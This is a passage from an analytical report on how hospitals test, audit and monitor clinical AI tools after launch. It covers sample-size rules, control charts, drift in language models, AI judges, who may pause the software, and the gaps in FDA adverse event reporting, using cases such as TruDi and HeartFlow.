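n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)² ÷ 0.1² = 0.689 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 69

All 69 patients must have the disease, because sensitivity is measured only in people who have it. If 5% of the hospital's patients have the disease, the test needs about 69 ÷ 0.05 = 1,380 patients. If 1% have it, the test needs about 6,900.

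The formula uses a smooth curve, but misses come in whole numbers, so 69 patients with the disease is slightly too few. If the hospital rejects the software at 12 or more misses out of 69, it has only a 75% chance of rejecting a product that detects 80% of cases. If it rejects at 11 or more, it has an 8% chance of rejecting a product that detects 90%. An exact calculation gives 78 patients with the disease, or about 1,560 patients in all, with rejection at 13 or more misses. The hospital should keep testing until it has 78 such patients, not until a fixed date, because the number in any 1,560 will vary.

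This rule favors the seller. Software that missed 12 of the 78 cases would pass, although it had found only 85% of them. A stricter hospital could assume that the sensitivity is 80% until the results make that implausible, which would take 83 patients with the disease and no more than 10 misses.

| Rule | Patients with the disease | All patients, at 5% prevalence | Chance that a true 90% product fails | Chance that a true 80% product passes |
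|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject at 13 or more misses | 78 | 1,560 | 4.5% | 19% |
| Accept only at 10 or fewer misses | 83 | 1,660 | 21% | 4% |

The lenient rule is adequate when the software is an extra check and clinicians still do all their usual work. The strict rule is better when the software will replace one of the people who now read the scans, because there may be nobody else to catch what it misses.

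Either way, most of the cost is in finding out which patients had the disease. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags about 136 of the 1,560 patients and leaves 1,424 unflagged, about 16 of whom have the disease. A random sample of 200 unflagged patients would include only about two of those 16. The hospital therefore has to determine whether each patient had the disease for almost all 1,560, or wait for a source such as a cancer registry to do so. Checking only the flagged patients is much cheaper and gives the positive predictive value, but that value could still be high if the software missed half of all cases.

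*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) calls for monitoring that would reveal poor results in particular ethnic groups. To check a group separately, a hospital needs 78 patients with the disease from that group. Few hospitals can find that many in small groups unless they pool their results with other hospitals.

Some hospitals may prefer to let a committee judge the results when they arrive. A committee can allow for problems that no rule covers, such as a broken scanner during the test. But it can also explain away a bad result. The hospital can prevent this by listing the permitted exceptions in the rule.

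### A limited launch

A silent test cannot show how people will use the software, so the next step is to give it to a few users. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic does this in stages for the imaging software it builds itself. Staff first check that the right scans reach the program and that it runs fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then use it in their daily work as part of a study. If it proves safe and useful, the clinic usually releases it at one site before the others. Volunteers are probably keener and more careful than the average user, so their results may be somewhat better than those the hospital sees later.

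Live use can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. Researchers watched clinicians use the language model advisor at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi and saw that slow computer systems often kept the advice from arriving in near real time. Korom and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that testing before launch had not shown this problem.

Penda also chose at random which clinicians would get the software, and kept it running silently for the others. The researchers could therefore count the warnings the second group would have seen and compare how the two groups treated similar patients. This is a very good design because it separates the software's effect from everything else that changed in the clinics at the same time.

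UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, used a stepped-wedge trial to test software that drafts notes from recordings of patients' visits. It randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three waves, which received the software one after another during the 24-week trial. Managers tend to like this design because everyone eventually gets the software, but the comparison group shrinks with each wave and then disappears.

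Launching everywhere at once is quicker, and may be the only practical choice if the hospital is retiring an old system on a fixed date. But the hospital can compare its results only with the previous year's, and a new wing or a bad flu season could account for any difference. For language model features that directly influence users, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance.

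### A monthly chart audit

After launch, a hospital should not rely on the maker to notice problems. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after launch. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says complaints and serious incidents alone are also unlikely to be adequate for generative AI.

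A chart audit looks at a random sample of outputs, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Suppose a seller advertises that 2% of its software's outputs contain an error, but the true rate is 6%. Each month a clinician reviews 200 outputs chosen at random, and the hospital investigates if 9 or more contain an error. The chance of reaching that number is:

P(9 or more) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 8

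Here p is the true error rate, and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from 200.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 200 | Chance of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2% |
| 3% | 6 | 15% |
| 6% | 12 | 85% |

The audit will usually catch a tripled error rate but miss one that has risen by half. If the software's true error rate is 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly audits is about 22%. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, and the simplest is to check a second random sample of 200. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 98% chance that the second sample won't raise another alarm.

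At ten minutes a chart, the audit takes about 33 hours a month. The reviewers need to decide on the right answer before they see the software's, because seeing it first can easily sway them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

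### Control charts

A control chart shows whether a result has changed more than chance would usually explain. It plots each month's figure around a centre line, with limits that usually lie three standard deviations above and below. For 200 outputs and an error rate of 2%, one standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200), or about 1 percentage point, so the upper limit is just under 5% and ten errors would cross it. The rule of nine is slightly more sensitive and raises slightly more false alarms.

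A slow decline can stay inside the limits for a long time. Suppose six monthly audits find 6, 7, 5, 8, 6 and 7 errors. None reaches nine, but together they make 39 errors where the advertised rate predicts 24, which would happen by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, catches this kind of decline by carrying the excess forward:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of errors in month t, and k is an allowance that the hospital subtracts each month. A good choice for k is 5, halfway between the 4 errors expected at 2% and the 6 expected at 3%. The running total for the six audits is then 1, 3, 3, 6, 7 and 9. If the hospital investigates when the total reaches 8, it does so in the sixth month. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

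Statisticians have long used such methods in health care. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using them to track how often clinicians disagree with AI on audited cases. They mention a related test that researchers applied retrospectively to deaths among patients of the Bristol children's heart unit and of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered patients.

The choice of centre line matters more than the choice of chart. If the hospital sets the centre line from the software's first months of use, and the software already had a 6% error rate then, the chart will signal only when the rate moves away from 6%. To detect software that was never as good as advertised, the hospital has to use the advertised error rate as the centre line or rely on the acceptance rule.

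Hospitals can also chart the inputs, such as patients' ages or scanner models. This takes much less work because it needs no correct answers. Dolin and colleagues treat a change in the data and a fall in performance as separate questions that need separate tests. New scanners may not reduce performance, and performance can fall without any visible change in the inputs.

### Why outcomes and overrides can mislead

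The most convincing check on an advisor is what happened to the patient afterwards, but that information can take weeks or years to arrive. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model that predicts which cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 30 days. The team behind the model used "leading indicators" of its performance to look for problems before the 30 days had passed.

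In radiology, a quick substitute is to compare the software's answer with the radiologist's report. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found this method fairly common because it is simple. The comparison is less reliable if the radiologist saw the software's answer first. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) promotes running several other models on the same scan and treating their disagreement as a sign of low confidence. This works in real time and doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but models that share a weakness will agree on the same mistake.

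Even once the outcome is known, the software may have changed it. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 50 would go into shock without extra treatment, and the software flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. In a silent test, its positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. After launch, staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent shock in 30 of the 40. Ten flagged patients still go into shock, as do the ten the software missed, so its measured positive predictive value falls to 10% and its sensitivity to 50%.

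| | Silent test | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by shock | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Patients in shock who had an alert | 40 of 50 | 10 of 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

Software that works can look much worse after launch, even though it has not changed, because treatment prompted by its alerts prevents the events it predicted. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses this problem for TREWS, a system that warns of septic shock. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) makes the same point about models that predict which patients will return to hospital, and concludes that the usual accuracy and AUC figures are biased unless the analysis allows for who received treatment. The bias can also make software look better than it is.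 If an alert leads a doctor to order extra tests, the tests may find a mild illness that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and the alert will seem to have been right.

One remedy is to count only patients who received ordinary care despite an alert. This works if they resemble the patients who were treated, but doctors usually treat the patients who look sickest. Another is to give more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat, which requires a good estimate of how likely each patient was to be treated. The cleanest remedy is to hide a small random share of alerts and see what happens to those patients. This is hard to justify once the hospital knows the alerts help, but easier during a limited launch, when the hospital does not yet know and some clinicians do not have the software anyway.

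Override rates, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, are quick and cheap to collect but hard to interpret. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found rates of 12% to 38% in the four studies that reported them. The rate may rise because the software is getting worse, the ward is busier, or doctors have already treated the patients by the time the alert arrives. It may fall because the software has improved or because staff have stopped checking its output. A very low rate can also mean that staff lack the expertise to disagree, as at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia.

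*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists clusters of overrides among the signals that senior clinicians and safety teams should interpret, alongside incident reports and changes in software or protocols. Such clusters are a sensible reason to review cases. To find out what the overrides mean, a reviewer has to randomly sample both accepted and dismissed alerts and determine in each case whether the clinician or the software was right.

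### What two hospitals found, and what it cost

The Mayo Clinic team has released 17 programs that process or measure medical images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began monitoring them in earnest in the spring of 2024. Before then, it often learned of a fault when a radiologist complained that a result was missing. Automatic emails now report crashes every day, staff review charts of usage and failures every week, and each program has a full review once a year.

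The weekly count of runs, the simplest measure, exposed two faults. A program that maps nerve pathways in the brain had stopped running because someone had renamed the scan it looked for. A prostate program had also stopped after a change to the hospital's computer systems, and the team retired that program because the hospital already had an alternative.

A third program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing. When it worked, specialists finished their part in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 44 without it. Each crash looked like an isolated case until the annual review showed that most involved the very large images and thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. The team stopped sending those images to the program and built a new model to handle them.

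All three faults left the clinic with no output, which is the easiest kind of fault to count. Cook and colleagues explain that detecting wrong outputs still depends on people, who mostly report them through the hospital's IT ticket system. For three of the programs, the team also keeps the specialists' corrected outlines, which show where the software went wrong. Other hospitals could do the same wherever staff routinely correct an advisor's output.

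UW Health's experience shows why automatic charts are not enough. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital introduced its note-drafting software to 20 clinicians between June and October 2024. Professional coders, who translate diagnoses into billing codes, checked whether the notes supported those codes and found that accuracy had fallen from 79% to 35%. The drop came from a change to the note template, not from the software. The hospital had removed the list of diagnoses when it simplified the template for the launch. After it restored the list and retrained staff, accuracy returned to 80%.

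The hospital also had an automatic system to detect unusual changes in how much clinicians used the software, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. During the template problem, all three measures moved in the expected direction, but each change was small enough to be due to chance. The coders who read the notes found the fault, and the automatic system alone would probably have missed it.

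The coders logged 598 hours and reviewed 797 visits, which is about 45 minutes per visit if all the hours went on those reviews. UW Health decided that it could not keep this up with more clinicians, so it built a language model to do the coders' job. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the coders' scores, but it found only 66% of the codes that they found. A correlation shows only that two sets of scores rise and fall together. The model may therefore be good enough to reveal a trend across thousands of notes, but not to find the errors in a particular one. Staff of Abridge, which sells the note-drafting software, were among the co-authors.

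Other hospitals' monitoring costs are hard to compare. In Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. The article also reports that a routine check at the University of Pennsylvania found that a model which predicts cancer patients' risk of death had become 7 percentage points worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss patients' wishes for end-of-life treatment.

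A hospital cannot look up a typical budget for this work either. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, of which 28% reported the cost of introducing the system and 57% the cost of running it. In the invented audit above, a hospital would spend about 400 hours a year reading charts for each product. A product that saves less staff time than that may not be worth buying, unless it also improves care.

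### What changes with language models

A conventional program usually gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model may not. Scientific American reports that a team at Mass General Brigham in Boston tested an application that helps genetic counsellors find relevant research, and got different results when they asked the same question several times in a short period.

If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 10% of the time, a single run will miss it nine times out of ten, and a tester needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers should run the most important questions many times and record the worst answer as well as the average. They also need enough different patients, because running 50 cases 20 times each gives 1,000 answers about only 50 patients.

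The model's developer can also change it without the hospital installing anything, as happened with GPT-4 in 2023. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise treating a product as a new version when its underlying model changes, even if its name stays the same. This is right because the silent test and the acceptance rule applied to the old model.

Repeating the whole silent test after each update would be too much work. Instead, the hospital can keep a fixed set of cases whose correct answers clinicians have already agreed on, and run the old and new versions on it before switching. It should compare the results case by case. Suppose each version answers 270 of 300 cases correctly. The new version may still have fixed 20 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If the new mistakes are missed drug allergies, the hospital should refuse the update. A sensible rule is to allow no new severe errors and only a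 small drop in the number of correct answers. A big change, such as a switch to a different company's model, still justifies a new silent test.

The fixed set no longer provides independent evidence if the vendor sees the cases or adjusts the product until it passes. The set also goes out of date, because it contains none of this year's new drugs or patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review fresh cases. The hospital can also rerun the set at regular intervals, in case the vendor has changed the product without saying so.

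To do any of this before an update goes live, the hospital needs advance notice. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) advises hospitals to require vendors to flag version changes that could affect safety. A contract should also let the hospital stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

The other difficulty is that a written answer has no single correct version to compare it with, and clinicians cannot read everything that these products write. Many teams use a second language model, known as an AI judge, to grade the output. Abou Mrad and colleagues collect several results that should make a hospital cautious:

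- In a test of eight judge designs, the judges noticed added or altered facts in a clinical note but could barely tell a complete note from one with a fact removed.
- In a study of advice on children's care, judges given a pass/fail instruction passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.
- In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, a change to the judge's instructions alone raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

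An AI judge can still be useful for sorting thousands of outputs, but a clinician has to review a random sample of those it passed. Otherwise, errors the judge cannot detect would go unnoticed. Clinicians can also disagree. Three urologists who reviewed the flags an AI auditor had raised in 124 consultations reached only slight to fair agreement on which ones mattered, so it is better to use two reviewers and a tie-breaker, as on the claim sheet.

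The judge can also drift, since it depends on a language model. If its scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. It helps to have the judge re-grade a fixed set of outputs that clinicians have already marked, because any change in those grades must come from the judge.

### Who can switch it off

Monitoring helps patients only if someone acts on the results. At Stanford Health Care, each AI system's monitoring plan sets out what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, 2025).

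A committee is the usual alternative to a single named person. It brings more kinds of expertise and is harder for an enthusiastic department head to overrule, but it may not meet for weeks. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes hospitals where a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model. That covers the necessary skills, but each person may assume that another will act. An automatic cut-off is fastest, but with the monthly audit above it would shut down a good product in about one year out of five. The vendor understands the software best but has the most to lose from switching it off.

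The best arrangement is probably to let one clinician pause the software without asking permission, and to have a committee decide within days whether to restart it. The clinician needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and neither of them should have championed the purchase. Joyce and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to keep the team that oversees a tool separate, if possible, from the team that introduces it.

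Here is such a plan for an invented advisor.

| Signal | How often the hospital checks | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output, or far fewer runs than usual | Every day, automatically | IT lead | Tells users the same day and traces the fault |
| Nine or more errors in 200 random outputs | Every month | Clinical lead | Draws a second sample within a week, and pauses the software if that also has nine or more |
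| Running total of excess errors reaches 8 | Every month | Clinical lead | Reviews the errors for a common cause and tells the committee |
| New version from the vendor | Before it goes live | Data scientist | Runs the fixed test set and refuses the update if it causes a new severe error |
| An error that may have seriously harmed a patient | Whenever someone reports it | Clinical lead or deputy | Pauses the software at once, saves the inputs and outputs, and reports the event |

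Whoever pauses the software also has to know what staff will do without it. At Mayo, specialists spent more than twice as long on each scan without the artery program, which a department could probably sustain for a week but perhaps not for a year. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to prepare a substitute workflow before launch. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that some software is itself a safeguard, such as software that blocks unsafe output or moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. They say a hospital should check the fallback before release.

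*Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that little evidence exists on how hospitals decide to retire these systems. Wang and Wang describe one case at a government hospital in Southeast Asia. The hospital launched a chatbot for staff in December 2023, and its departments had to keep the content up to date on top of their other work. Few people used it, and other systems did much the same job. After a review of costs and benefits, the hospital's innovation team recommended closing it for these reasons, not because it gave wrong answers, and management did so in February 2025.

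## What the FDA's adverse event reports catch and miss

A hospital that finds a dangerous error and pauses its software protects only its own patients. Other hospitals using the same product may learn of the problem if someone files an adverse event report. US rules require some people, but not others, to file these reports.

### Who has to report, and how quickly

The FDA's Medical Device Reporting regulation dates from December 1995. It requires a manufacturer to tell the agency when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a repeat of the same fault would probably play a part in killing or seriously injuring someone. The information can come "from any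 source", according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

The manufacturer usually has 30 calendar days to report an event after becoming aware of it. It has five working days if the event calls for action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health", or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. The FDA's guide *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that a company generally becomes aware as soon as any of its employees does. A complaint to a sales representative therefore starts the 30 days.

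Hospitals have lighter duties, which the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out alongside those of manufacturers and importers.

| Who | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause either | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| Importer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
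| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient clinic | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |
| Doctor's own office | No duty | No duty | No duty | None |

Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics must also send the FDA a yearly summary of their death and serious injury reports. These reporting rules do not apply to software that the FDA does not regulate as a device.

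For AI advisors, the most important gap is that hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions. Suppose software fails to flag a bleed on a brain scan, but a radiologist spots it ten minutes later and the patient is not harmed. Because there was no harm, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. The manufacturer might have to report the miss, but only if it heard about it, and a radiologist who corrects the software several times a week is unlikely to write to the company each time.

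The FDA defines a malfunction as any failure of a device to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim in its labelling, or otherwise perform as intended. So if the label says that the software finds 90% of strokes and it finds 80%, it has arguably malfunctioned. Harm can also be indirect, as when a wrong test result delays treatment. But a salesperson's spoken promise is not labelling, so a product can fall far short of it and still meet its specifications.

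### One report from the bedside to MAUDE

HeartFlow sells software that uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries. On 18 January 2019, a patient had this analysis and got a negative result. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been a false negative. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart. Babic and colleagues found the case in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse event reports.

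If the hospital judged the injury serious, it had ten working days to tell HeartFlow, but it did not have to tell the FDA until its next yearly summary. HeartFlow then had 30 days to report the injury to the FDA. The FDA expects a company to make a "good faith effort" to find out what happened, including at least one written request for information. If the company later learns something that changes its account, it has another 30 days to send a supplementary report.

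HeartFlow filed the event as an injury. After investigating, it blamed a mistake by an analyst, not the software. Before publishing such a report, the FDA removes trade secrets and anything that identifies the patient or the hospital. MAUDE carries a notice that a report is not an admission that the device caused the event.

Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because the analyst, not the device, made the mistake. That seems too strict. The FDA lists user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so HeartFlow appears to have followed the rule. To the hospital, the product was the answer it received, whether the analyst or the software got it wrong. But Babic and colleagues are right that anyone who counts injury reports to measure how often the AI fails will wrongly include this one.

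The case could easily have gone unreported. Doctors at a different hospital might not have known about the earlier result. If the patient had died at home, there might have been no second scan. And if a doctor or nurse advising HeartFlow had reasonably concluded that its product played no part, the company could have kept the case in its own files without reporting it.

### What Babic and colleagues found in the database

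Babic and colleagues linked 823 FDA-cleared AI devices to only 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year on devices of all kinds, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

The reports were also concentrated on a handful of products. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them, against about 85% for devices without AI. Their table does not fit the 98% figure. It sorts the reports by product code, a three-letter label for a type of device, and the four largest codes together have 776 reports, or 82%. Four devices could account for more than that only if reports on a single device appeared under several codes. Perhaps they meant fewer than 5% of devices. On either reading, more than 750 of the 823 devices had no reports.

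Two products that most people would not think of as AI advisors made up 63% of the reports. A Biomérieux laboratory instrument, which identifies microbes by comparing samples with stored profiles, had 319 reports, mostly of misidentified microbes. Such errors can be life-threatening, but Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how serious these were. DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app, had 275 reports. Many of these described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that either product is worse than its rivals, since the two companies may be more careful about reporting.

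Manufacturers classified 857 of the 943 reports (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths. Among devices without AI, 77% of reports were classified as malfunctions. Both deaths involved users of the Dario monitor. In November 2018, a woman told the company that her husband had died, and it later became clear that the device had nothing to do with his death. In February 2019, a family reported the death of another user, who had had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved. The FDA reserves the "death" category for cases in which the device may have played a part, so these two reports look misclassified. Someone who relied on the category alone would count two deaths from AI devices, although the record supports none.

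Much of the other information was missing, and more often than for devices in general.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure for missing locations may be too high. Babic and colleagues count 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", which come to 65%. The problem is mostly database-wide, since nine in ten reports on other devices also lack locations. But it matters more for AI, because AI's performance varies so much from one place to another. The Mayo Clinic was able to trace its artery program's crashes to a new type of scanner because it had its own records of each failure. Nobody could trace such a pattern across hospitals from reports without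 locations.

Some of the gaps are not the manufacturers' fault. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to help it investigate, and in another that the user had not replied to several messages. Other gaps may be the manufacturers' fault. In *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, Kenner (2026) describes a study of medical devices generally, which found that the FDA had let some companies send in incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that this led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

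The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a single database for all the products it regulates. According to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, the new system opened on 11 March 2026 with reports on drugs, vaccines and some other products, and the agency planned to add devices by the end of May. The FDA said reports would appear in real time instead of every quarter. Researchers will be able to spot a cluster of reports sooner, but will still struggle to interpret it if fields in the reports are blank.

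### Failures that no single patient reveals

Babic and colleagues argue that the system would miss many of the ways AI goes wrong even if every report were complete and correctly classified. Suppose an advisor gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. That alone is not a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. But if the advisor gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is badly calibrated. Detecting this requires looking at the whole group, and adverse event reports describe one patient at a time.

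A gap as wide as the one in this example would be fairly easy to notice. If the 80% were right, the chance of finding the disease in three or fewer of the first ten patients would be less than 1 in 1,000. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the true figure were 70%, a hospital would need about 110 patients with an 80% score to have a good chance of detecting the error, by the formula given earlier for sensitivity. One doctor may take years to see that many patients and is unlikely to be keeping count.

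Errors that fall mainly on one group of patients are just as hard to see. Babic and colleagues imagine software that screens moles for skin cancer by relying on the contrast between the mole and the skin around it, and so might wrongly flag harmless moles more often in pale patients. Each error would look like an ordinary false alarm, and the pattern would show only if somebody compared patients who were alike in everything except skin colour.

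Babic and colleagues' other main example is a triage advisor that doctors in a busy emergency department stop looking at because it does not help them. The doctors have no reason to call this a malfunction, and the manufacturer may never hear about it. A hospital may therefore be paying for a product that changes nothing but has no reports in MAUDE. Babic and colleagues compare the problem to crime statistics, which count arrests rather than offences. Doctors at Manipal Hospitals cut back on Watson for Oncology in much the same way.

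People can also misread correct output. Some models express risk as log odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance and 0.5 means about 62%. A nurse who took 0.5 to mean 50% would underestimate the patient's risk, even though the software worked as intended.

Babic and colleagues are right that the present system misses these problems, but the main reason may be that the reporting regulation does not require companies to measure performance. The duty to report begins when a company becomes aware of a problem, so a company that never checks may never have anything to report. The definition of a malfunction may be a smaller obstacle, because the FDA's guidance includes any failure to meet a claim in the labelling. The guidance also mentions trend analysis as one way a company can learn that it needs to act urgently. A manufacturer that measured its stroke software in 20 hospitals and found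 a sensitivity of 80%, against 90% on the label, would have a hard time arguing that it had nothing to report.

The codes that describe what went wrong also suit physical faults better than gradual losses of accuracy. In openFDA's counts for June to October 2026, the most common code was for incorrect or imprecise results, with about 250,000 uses, and the second was for implants that failed to bond with bone. Others in the top 40 describe leaks, fractures, dead batteries and lost wireless connections, and "Computer Software Problem" had about 10,000 uses. A wrong answer from an AI advisor would probably go under the most common code, together with bad readings from other devices. None of the top 40 codes is for a product that has become less accurate across many patients.

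Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA regular performance updates as well as reports of individual events. Hospitals may also supply some of the missing figures. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported in November that ECRI, a nonprofit, was seeking American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use.

### TruDi before and after AI

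The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021. The new software used machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and find the shortest safe path between two points the surgeon chose.

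Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared the reports before and after the change. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before it, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of those cases the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two more had strokes after an operation damaged a major artery.

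Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases, and Reuters could not verify them. The company said in court filings that it only distributed the system and did not design or make it.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports showed only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. The first statement is a little too dismissive, because many of the reports allege that the system showed an instrument in the wrong position. But Integra is right that an allegation does not establish a cause.

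Eight reports in about three years is fewer than three a year. A hundred in about four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. That sounds damning, but the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × failures per operation × share of failures that somebody reports

The first is the denominator, the number of times surgeons used the system. Reuters gives no figure for it, and MAUDE does not record it. Without it, several very different histories would produce the same ninefold rise:

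| Operations | Failures per operation | Share of failures reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times as many | Unchanged | Unchanged | Nine times as many |
| Three times as many | Unchanged | Three times as high | Nine times as many |
| Three times as many | Twice as high | One and a half times as high | Nine times as many |
| Unchanged | Nine times as high | Unchanged | Nine times as many |

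In the first two rows, AI has made the system no more dangerous, while in the last it may have made it nine times more dangerous. Use of a new surgical product often grows in its early years, and a lawsuit or news story can prompt people to report problems they otherwise wouldn't have. The FDA also sometimes gets several reports about one incident. All of these would raise the number of reports whether or not the AI was at fault.

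Even with the number of operations, an investigator would need to know which version of the software ran in each one and whether the surgeon used the AI features. The AI identified anatomy and planned routes, while most of the injury reports concern the position of instruments, which the system presumably tracked before 2021 as well. The same surgeon performed both of the operations that led to lawsuits, perhaps only because he used TruDi more than most. Even so, the two strokes are weaker evidence about the software than two strokes under different surgeons would be.

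The increase is still a good reason to investigate. The manufacturer could compare the failure rate per operation before and after the update, and between surgeons who used the AI features and those who did not. Integra's reply, as Reuters quotes it, includes no such comparison.

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on products in the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of these, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. This percentage doesn't measure the share of events due to AI, because some people filing reports would not know that an algorithm was involved, and a report can mention software that was working properly.

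The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports alone cannot show how often an event happens or what caused it.

### What the reports catch

Adverse event reports work best when one case is enough to show that something is wrong. The FDA (2026) published several examples in its April newsletter for MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report problems to the agency. In one, a patient received part of a jaw implant that the manufacturer had made for somebody else. In another, a patient had a severe burn after lying on a warming device during a nine-and-a-half-hour operation. A third facility reported that patches sewn over the membrane around the brain had thinned and leaked within weeks.

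Reports that a patient received someone else's jaw implant justify action even without a count of how many implants were used, because this should never happen. One missed case from an AI advisor is much weaker evidence of a problem, because even a product that works as advertised misses some cases.

The database is also good for learning what kinds of harm occur. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* (Gopannagari, Achuta and colleagues, 2026) covers 33 reports on two non-AI devices that treat high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidney's arteries. Fifteen reports concerned damage to blood vessels, including five torn kidney arteries. Four concerned staff using an expired catheter, a mistake a hospital can prevent without knowing how often it happens. Gopannagari and colleagues could not calculate rates or compare the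 two devices because there is no reliable public count of procedures.

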